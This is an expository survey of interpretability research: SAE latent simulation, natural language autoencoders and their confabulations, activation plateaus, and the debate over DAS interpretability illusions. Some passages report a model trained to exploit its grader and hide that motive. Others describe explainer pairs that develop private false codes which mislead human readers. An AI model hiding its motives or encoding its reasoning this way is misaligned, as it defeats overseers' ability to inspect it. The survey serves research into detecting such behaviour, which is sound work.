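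Even with this help, the explanations added very little. The transcoder alone raised Pythia's loss to that of a version trained on 25% of the data. When Llama predicted all the latents, the loss matched that of a version trained on 10% to 15% of the data, about as bad as setting the MLP's output to zero. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results. Without calibration, simulating even 20% of the latents ruined the model's performance.

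Paulo and Belrose blame explanations that fit too many passages. Since almost all latents are inactive at any token, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The table shows how many latents would be wrongly marked active before calibration, and what share of the latents marked active would be correct if Llama also identified all 32 that really are active.

| Inactive latents correctly identified | Wrongly active latents | Share of active latents that are right |
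|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

The actual rate was about 80%. Calibration removes most of the false alarms, but it also removes many latents that should have stayed active.

Calibration also needs a lot of data. The average latent is active in only about ten of the 10,000 passages that Paulo and Belrose used for Llama's predictions, so the cutoff for each latent is a rough estimate. With 1,000 passages, the results were much worse. When they calibrated to the real strengths in the test passages, the simulated latents did beat zeroing the output. They expect more passages to have a similar effect, but 10,000 passages already required 327 million predictions.

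Their lab, EleutherAI, had run into the same problem with Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with 131,000 latents, about 50 of them active at a time. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified 90% of the inactive latents but wrongly marked the remaining 13,000 or so as active. It found only 42% of the active ones. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama found 44%, so the size of the simulator doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Giving the smaller model each explanation's score from earlier tests helped more, raising the figure to 58%. Even when Llama rated only active latents, the correlation between its ratings and their actual strengths was at most 0.21.

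These explanations may be true but too broad. A latent described as "legal terms" might be active on only a small subset of legal terms, which the description doesn't specify. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing explanations by contrasting latents that are easy to confuse.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that generates a new explanation for every activation and doesn't need a dictionary. It trains two copies of the language model being explained. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's vector in its prompt and writes an explanation $z$ of a few paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only $z$ and estimates $h$. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

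Training minimises the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2\,\right],$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}.$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. All activations are scaled to length 1, so the text doesn't have to convey their length.

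An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and summarize the features it guesses a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4.

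Reinforcement learning then improves both models. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write explanations like those that led to a smaller error. A penalty limits how far it drifts from its earlier style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the new explanations. The final FVE was 0.6 to 0.8.

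The objective does not require the text to be readable or true. In early runs without the warm start, the FVE sometimes rose while the text became gibberish.

Like an SAE's encoder, the verbalizer reads the activation before describing it, so even a high FVE doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the activation from the input. The reconstructor is also a large language model, so the way it turns the description back into numbers is much harder to inspect than a table of labelled vectors or the equation of a helix.

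NLAs have nevertheless helped researchers find things they could check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, as if the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples with a translated prompt and an untranslated answer, and they found some.

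In another test, an automated investigator examined a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it and to hide this motive. Without access to the training data, the investigator found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used an NLA, and in less than 3% when it used other interpretability tools.

### Steering by editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing the text would change the model's behaviour in the expected way. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model tended to end the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times.

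They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the real activation:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h^* = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

The steering worked about half the time, producing completions such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The model stopped using "rabbit" once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, where the added vector is half as long as the activation.

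The researchers choose $\alpha$ by hand, so the text determines only the direction of the change. As in the edit from Mary to Alice, $h$ still contains everything the explanation leaves out.

The researchers also tried completely replacing the real activation with one reconstructed from the edited text and scaled to the original activation's length. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier work had found the rhyme being planned. They suggest that the plan in Opus may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

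In Haiku, an activation built from text was good enough to control the rhyme. But "mouse" was in the edited text, so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment, on Opus, avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the resulting difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, even though the edit added no numbers to the text. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

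A successful edit supports only the part of the explanation that changed. The couplet explanation also included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), cites as an invented quotation. Both versions of the explanation contained this line, so its effect on the difference $\Delta$ would largely have cancelled out.

### How many of the claims are true

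Such inventions are common. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They had a language model split the explanations into single claims and compare each claim with the text that had produced the activation.

| Model explained | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support | Accuracy at choosing the real continuation from ten, using only the explanation |
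|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The explanations are informative even though most of their claims fail the check. For example, one source text read "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA's explanation correctly described the text as giving someone's real name, but it included three different names, all wrong.

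The check can test claims about the text, but not claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which are the ones that make NLAs interesting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at several tokens were more often true, so they recommend giving those claims more weight and reading explanations for their themes.

In principle, the reconstructor might help distinguish true claims from false ones. A false claim doesn't describe the activation, so deleting it should increase reconstruction error only slightly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in error. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the topic increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The results were too noisy to judge individual claims reliably.

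If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training on reconstruction should gradually favour them, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, another open model, and found that unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement. The correlation in Lek and colleagues' runs doesn't prove that better reconstruction requires more false claims, because both increased during training.

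### Why a false claim costs so little

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with false alternatives instead of deleting them. Only about 2% of these replacements noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. A similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general meaning and not on particular facts.

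Much of the missing detail may not be in the activation. Simple classifiers trained on the activations were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. The summaries in the warm start are full of details and quotations, so the verbalizer probably learned to supply details even when it had nothing to base them on.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how well the reconstructor distinguishes wrong details and wrong topics, again with an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned several explanations into activations, which were compared with the real activation. The NLA's own explanation produced a closer match than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were copies of that explanation with one claim changed, such as "copyright"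 instead of "trademark", the original produced the closer match only 60.2% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance given the standard error of 6.7 points.

The geometry explains why. The reconstruction is typically 22° away from the real activation, and changing one token moves it by about 1.6°. The direction of this movement is almost perpendicular to the existing error. If it were exactly perpendicular, the new error would be

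$$\arccos\left(\cos 22° \times \cos 1.6°\right) \approx 22.06°,$$

an increase of only 0.06°. Denamganaï measured the same average increase for explanations with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78°, about 30 times as much, and using another conversation's explanation increased it by 23.86°. The reconstructor therefore penalises a true account in different words more than a false account in nearly the same words.

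One weakness of the comparison is that Denamganaï treats the NLA's original explanation as true, while Lek and colleagues' results suggest that most claims from an NLA for this model are unsupported. Where the original claim was false, the test compares two false claims, and neither should have an advantage. The reconstructor might do better if every original claim were true.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what that activation does. The reconstruction score measures only whether the text contains that information.

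### An NLA trained on false statements

The clearest demonstration comes from a July 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B, which tested how much an NLA depends on the summaries used for the warm start. The researchers trained one NLA normally. For another, they told Claude to identify the important features of each text and write false statements related to them. For example, Claude wrote that a Latin American textile craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

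After the warm start, the reconstructor working from Claude's false statements had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for its counterpart working from the normal summaries. Reinforcement learning then closed most of the gap.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

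The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of what it wrote was implausible, meaning not true of the source text. Training made the second NLA slightly more truthful but the normal NLA less truthful.

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that a few true elements account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the text's last words correctly, and the NLA learned to do the same. The last token matters a lot because the activation comes from that position. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an NLA can reconstruct activations without any true information.

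The second explanation is that false statements can be informative if they are false in a consistent way. Suppose a verbalizer always writes "Portugal" when the text is about Peru, and "Peru" when it is about Portugal. A reconstructor trained with it can learn to swap them back. More generally, let $\pi$ be any reversible substitution of words. If the verbalizer applies $\pi$ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it, then

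$$AR\left(\pi^{-1}\left(\pi(AV(h))\right)\right) = AR(AV(h)).$$

The reconstruction error is exactly the same, but a human reader would now be misled.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small experiments on synthetic stories and marketplace descriptions, where the true content was known exactly. All five pairs of models trained in the standard way developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto then tested the explanations with a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's outputs. Changing the false wording worsened the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in 8% to 23% with the new one. Changing true claims still worsened the new reconstructor's results, so a separately trained reconstructor can detect a private code.

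The large NLAs don't seem to rely on codes this much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points, and the FVE fell only slightly. These results make a code based on exact wording unlikely, but they wouldn't rule out a consistent swap of Peru and Portugal, because a faithful translation keeps the swap.

The replication covers only one fairly small, dated model, and it used 20,000 documents, whereas Anthropic's standard setup for this model used 100,000. Larger models may do better. In Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were true, even though its FVE was only 0.61. Comparing the FVEs of two NLAs therefore doesn't show which is more truthful.

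The warm start affects the style of the text more than the score. In a quick follow-up, one of the researchers trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the source instead of summarising it. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.67, although most of its quotations were invented passages with a similar theme or tone.

### Changing what the reconstructor has to do

Lek and colleagues argue that part of the problem is requiring a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the explanation correctly describes it as horizontal. Guessing "left" gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, averaging 2. Guessing "up" always gives 2. The average error without any explanation is also 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for its useful information.

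An alternative called Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the real activation along with the explanation, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out "up". The verbalizer receives a reward for each noise level at which its explanation makes the activation easier to recover.

The table compares Flow-NLA with Lek and colleagues' own standard NLAs. The last two columns show how accurately another model could classify the source text, for example by topic or tense, from the explanation alone.

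| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Same, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The explanations stayed about as informative by this measure, but most of their claims still failed the check. The new reward also favours text that helps predict the activation, whether or not the text is true. Denamganaï proposes a more direct remedy: training on comparisons between true accounts and closely matched false ones. This would require knowing which accounts are true, and nobody knows that for claims about a model's plans or beliefs.

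Dingeto instead changes the model that the NLA has to explain. The method, RECAP, trains this model to keep chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read from its activations. In the synthetic experiments, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia 160M, classifiers could read the chosen content reliably, but a new verbalizer stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never for a control model. The classifiers could also help check the text, since they usually scored the verbalizer's true claims higher than its false ones. But RECAP works only for content chosen in advance, and it makes a changed version of the model easier to explain, not the original.

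## Whether a constructed activation is one the model would produce

All of these tests use a network's later layers to check whether an inserted vector is right. But those layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces, and a vector built from labels, a formula or a written explanation may be unlike any of them. The output then shows how the network processes an unusual vector, which may differ from how it processes a real one. Recombined activations can have the same problem. Each piece comes from a real run, but the two pieces may never occur together.

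### Plateaus around real activations

Slightly altering a real activation changes a model's output less than slightly altering an arbitrary vector does. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran ten-token passages of web text through GPT-2 small and altered the last token's residual stream after the first layer. They started with either the real activation or a random vector drawn to match real activations in their average and in how much they vary in each direction, then rotated it in a random direction. When they started with a real activation, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, whereas with a random vector they changed immediately. The region around a real activation where predictions barely change is called an activation plateau.

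A second experiment always started from a real activation and rotated it toward either another real activation or a random vector. The predictions changed sooner when the target was a real activation, which suggested that the network is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because much of the difference may come from effects of the choice of baseline that Lee and Heimersheim discovered.

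The experiments tested a prediction about superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so each active feature slightly activates others, and the network needs a way to suppress this noise. A small random change would activate thousands of features, each too weakly to matter. A commenter pointed out that plateaus don't require superposition, because a model that predicts text well has to give similar outputs for similar inputs and therefore tolerate small changes around real activations. Heimersheim replied that this gives a reason for plateaus but doesn't explain how the network produces them.

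Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced activation plateaus to the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. They gradually blended the activations of two texts that differed only in the last token. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's (the plateau) and then switched abruptly to the second's, and each layer made the switch sharper. For other pairs, the output changed steadily. Holding the MLPs' outputs constant during the blending removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect.

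*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that plateaus are absent in randomly initialised models, emerge during training, and have sharper boundaries in larger models. Because plateaus depend on training, they are a useful standard for constructed activations, since the usual SAE scores often fail to distinguish a trained model from a random one. But plateaus also make sufficiency tests more lenient. If the output hardly changes within 40° of a real activation, a constructed activation can differ from it noticeably and still produce the right answer.

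### Directions that end a plateau sooner

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, revisited sensitive directions with a stricter comparison. They computed "contrastive" directions by averaging the differences between the activations for paired prompts. For example, pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" gave a direction for gender. They rotated real activations toward one contrastive direction, toward another, and toward mixtures of the two, and each time recorded the angle at which the change in a late layer crossed a threshold.

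Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be these angles for the two pure directions, and $\alpha$ the angle for a mixture whose proportions depend on $\varphi$. They fitted an exponent $p$ to

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

At $p = 2$, once we adjust for the network's sensitivity to each pure direction, a step along a mixture ends the plateau as easily as a step along a pure direction. At larger $p$, the step along a mixture has to be longer, so the network is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of them.

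The median exponent in Gemma-2-9B was 2.30 for contrastive directions and 2.19 for SAE latents. It was about 2 for random directions, principal components, and averaged differences between unrelated activations. The averaged differences are the most demanding control because they differ from the contrastive directions only in that the paired prompts share no concept. Contrastive directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models.

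The effect is small, however. For two equally sensitive directions, $\sin\alpha$ is larger for an even mixture than for a pure direction by a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$, or about 5% at $p = 2.30$ and 3% at $p = 2.19$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that their directions only approximate the network's real features, which would weaken the effect. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4, and it fell toward 2 as they rotated the directions away from those features. A high exponent also doesn't prove that a direction is a feature, since preliminary searches for directions with high exponents found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

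### Activations composed from SAE latents

If SAE latents are the parts of an activation, a researcher should be able to combine them into new activations that the network processes like real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GPT-2 small, again after the first layer, using two main methods to build the activations.

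The frequency recipe keeps only how often latents are active, and how strongly:

1. Encode a real activation with the SAE to get its active latents and their strengths.
2. Replace each active latent with one drawn from the ten latents closest to it in how often they are active.
3. Give each new latent the strength of the one it replaced, and decode.

The geometry recipe also copies some of the angles between latents, measured by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones):

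1. Encode a real activation and find its strongest latent.
2. Take the 100 latents closest to it in frequency, and choose the one whose cosine similarity with it is nearest to 0.42, the average similarity between two real activations.
3. For each other active latent, measure its similarity to the original strongest latent, and choose a latent with the same similarity to the new strongest one.
4. Give each new latent the strength of the one it replaced, and decode.

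The researchers then moved from a real activation toward each constructed one in 100 equal steps and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest. They repeated this 1,000 times for each type of target. They compared the distribution of these steps with the distribution for real targets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the runs toward real targets had reached their fastest change by step 45, but only 32% of those toward constructed targets had, the gap at that step would be 0.28. A KS of 0 means the distributions are identical.

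| Target | Average step of fastest change | KS, equal steps | KS, steps scaled to the target's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometry recipe | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Frequency recipe | 49.6 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Latents chosen at random, with the original strengths | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Random point with realistic statistics | 52.5 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

With equal steps, activations built with the geometry recipe behave much like real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that it matters which latents occur together, so a real activation is not just a "bag of SAE latents".

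The last column weakens that conclusion. The geometry recipe picks a strongest latent that resembles the original one, which puts the target closer to the starting point, and a closer target produces its change at an earlier step. When the researchers scaled the steps so that every run covered the whole distance to its target, the two recipes scored almost the same. They write that both recipes still did better than randomly chosen latents, but by the KS statistic the random latents were slightly closer to real activations. Both recipes and the random latents did much better than random points. This test supports SAE latents as building blocks more than any particular rule for combining them.

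In a second test, the researchers started at each constructed activation, moved in a random direction, and recorded how far they got before the final layer's activation changed by a set amount. The region around real activations was clearly the flattest. Activations from the geometry recipe had no more of a plateau than random points, and those from the frequency recipe had even less. The SAE's reconstruction error contributed little to this failure, so the problem seems to be the combination of latents.

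The plateau result is the stronger evidence against treating an activation as an unstructured collection of latents. An SAE's formula allows any set of latents at any strengths, but the network produces only some of these combinations. Neither recipe accounts for which latents tend to be active together, so either could, for example, include a latent for "poodle" without one for "dog". The labelled sums for the Mary and John sentences might do better, because they are meant to represent particular texts and the recipes' activations are not. The geometry recipe also didn't closely reproduce the angles between latents in real activations. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, and better recipes might produce plateaus.

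### Success through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how swapping a single direction between two runs can produce exactly the predicted output through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks a variable, such as which name comes first in the sentence, but is "causally disconnected", meaning that it has no effect on anything later in the network. The second is "dormant", meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Let the base activation be (−1, 0) and the source activation (1, 0), so that they differ by (2, 0).

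Swapping either coordinate alone does nothing, since later layers ignore the first and the second is the same in both runs. Now use a distributed interchange intervention to swap along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead:

$$h^* = h_b + \left(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\right)v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The difference of (2, 0) has become a change of (1, 1). The second coordinate moves from 0 to 1, a value it never takes on real inputs, and this changes the output. If the output changes as predicted, the network appears to store the variable along the diagonal. But copying the whole source activation would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

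A search method such as DAS can easily find such a diagonal, because it selects directions whose swaps produce the intended output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on GPT-2 small to search for a direction that encodes which name comes first in the Mary and John sentences. They searched at the last token, both inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the share of the original logit difference that each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the aim of the patch.

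| What the patch replaced | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. Inside the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. Swapping the whole activation there makes the model slightly more confident in the right name.

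MLPs have many disconnected directions. In this one, a matrix turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the output. In the residual stream, every direction affects at least one later component. For the middle row, Makelov and colleagues therefore removed only the part that doesn't affect where the name-mover heads attend.

They expect to find misleading directions in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the variable along with everything else in the stream, and some direction in its output will affect the later component even if the MLP doesn't use the variable. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found such a direction, and its effect was even stronger.

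The same problem arose with facts in GPT2-XL. Swapping one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also showed that such a swap is roughly equivalent to a popular method of editing facts in a model's weights. This may explain an earlier finding that the method works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit is still useful for changing the answer, but it doesn't show where the fact was stored.

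In the two-coordinate example, the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) both track the variable, and their effects on the output cancel exactly, so one could also say that the network stores the variable twice and that the swap changes only one copy. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair of directions.

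### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful description of the network can include such directions.

Their main argument uses a small network from the original paper. For an input $x$, the network computes the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues regard the third value as the one that really carries the input. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping the third value gives the correct output of 5. Swapping the component along the diagonal of the first two values changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). This also gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but the change in output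 comes from the dormant second value.

Wu and colleagues then apply the check from the table above to the third value. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with only the second vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The supposedly genuine direction loses 80% of its effect, so it counts as an illusion.

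That figure depends on leaving the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length 1, and the patch then gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. Their broader criticism of the check still holds in this network. Removing the disconnected part of the misleading diagonal leaves a vector that points the same way as (0, 0.4, 0.2), so after rescaling it also gives 5. The check passes both directions, so it can't tell them apart. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in such a simple network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles.

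Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 experiment a failure to find anything, because the direction in the MLP changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. They point out that the logit difference can halve while behaviour stays the same, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This example understates the effect in GPT-2, where removing 46.7% of the logit difference lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

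Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiment on facts is more serious. The researchers found each direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS only had to find some direction that produced the source's answer, so its success reveals little about how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

Both sides agree that these directions exist and are probably common. The GPT-2 results are good reason not to interpret the MLP direction as the model's usual mechanism, especially since patching the whole activation fails and a similar direction exists with random weights. But the results don't justify abandoning DAS, which passed the same checks in the residual stream.

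### How often interventions leave the natural range

The diagonal swap is an extreme example of an intervention producing unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how often this happens and when it matters.

Combining coordinates from two natural activations can give a point outside the region they came from. Suppose the natural activations for some class of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper proves that for every convex region except a box aligned with the axes, some swap of this kind gives a point outside the region. In a box, every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Rotating the activations first, as DAS does, keeps every swap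 inside the region only if the region is a box in the new coordinates.

The researchers also tested three methods for divergence in practice: adding the average difference between two conditions, reconstructing activations with an SAE, and swapping subspaces that Boundless DAS had found in Alpaca. They measured how far, on average, the altered activations would have to move for their distribution to match the natural one. With every method, even those with accurate results on behaviour, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

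### When an unnatural activation matters

Divergence is harmless when it lies in a direction that later layers don't use, because it doesn't change the output. Some unusual combinations are harmless even in directions that later layers do use. Suppose the network uses only the sign of variable B, whose strength is normally 3 when variable A is high and 1 when A is low. Copying B's value from a low-A input into a high-A input creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but B is still positive, so the network responds correctly.

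Whether a deviation is harmless depends on the claim the researcher wants to support. A deviation that cancels out before the output doesn't undermine the claim that a change at one layer leads to a certain answer, but it could undermine a claim about the layers in between, where it may have changed the computation.

In one of the paper's examples, a network answers "A" if any of three units is active. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural class-B inputs activate none. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to a class-B activation:

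$$(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5).$$

The network now answers "A", as the hypothesis predicted. But it reaches that answer using only the third unit, which is inactive for all natural inputs of either class.

Such a route can also cause errors that appear only in other contexts. The paper extends the network to receive a context signal and to allow the answer "C". When the signal is 0.5, the altered activation still leads to "A". At 0.8 it leads to "C", although a natural activation wouldn't, so an experimenter who tested only at 0.5 would miss the error.

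### Training interventions to stay closer to real activations

The paper's proposed remedy changes how researchers train DAS. For each swap, they find natural inputs that already have the combination of values the swap is supposed to create, and average their activations to get a target $h_{CL}$. Training then also penalises the distance between this target and the altered activation $h^*$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{DAS} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\|h^* - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h^*, h_{CL})\right).$$

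Here $\mathcal{L}_{DAS}$ is the usual DAS loss, and $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the penalty. In Alpaca's price-checking task, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

A second version applies the penalty only to the directions that DAS assigns to a variable. The researchers tested it on artificial activations with two known features and ten classes, using the penalty alone instead of the usual training. The average distance from the natural distribution along those features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. When they trained on one group of classes and tested on another, this version did better than ordinary DAS, and alignments with larger divergence in training tended to be less accurate on the new classes.

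This is evidence, though only from a simple artificial setting, that staying close to natural activations can help a result generalise. The method also reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and it needs natural inputs with the right combination of values. The Alpaca dataset contained few of these, so the researchers had to generate more.

The average can also be a poor target. In the three-unit network, the two natural class-A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates none of the units, so the network doesn't classify it as "A". Activations built from conditional means can have the same problem, because if real activations lie on a curve, their average usually lies off it.

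### Checks an experimenter can run

The simplest check is to compare the constructed activation's distance from real activations with the distances between real activations. If the explanation specifies which input the vector stands for, the best comparison is that input's real activation. Otherwise, the researcher can use the nearest real activations with the same labels. Checking the vector's length alone is not enough, because a vector of typical length can still point in a direction that real activations never take.

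If the vector is unusual, the next step is to find out whether the unusual part affects the output. The same paper gives a procedure for this:

1. Find the real activations closest to the constructed one, among those for the same class of input.
2. Use principal components to find the few directions along which these neighbours vary most.
3. Project the constructed activation onto the flat surface that these directions define, and call the remainder $v$.
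4. Add $v$ to many real activations and record the largest change in the output.

A negligible change suggests that $v$ can be ignored when making claims about the output, but $v$ may still have an effect in combination with the constructed activation or in a context that the researcher didn't try.

The researcher can also insert the projected activation itself. If the model no longer gives the predicted answer, the result depended on the unnatural part. If the later layers have units that switch on and off, the researcher can look for units that are active after the intervention but never for real inputs of that class. In the class-A example, this check would reveal the third unit.

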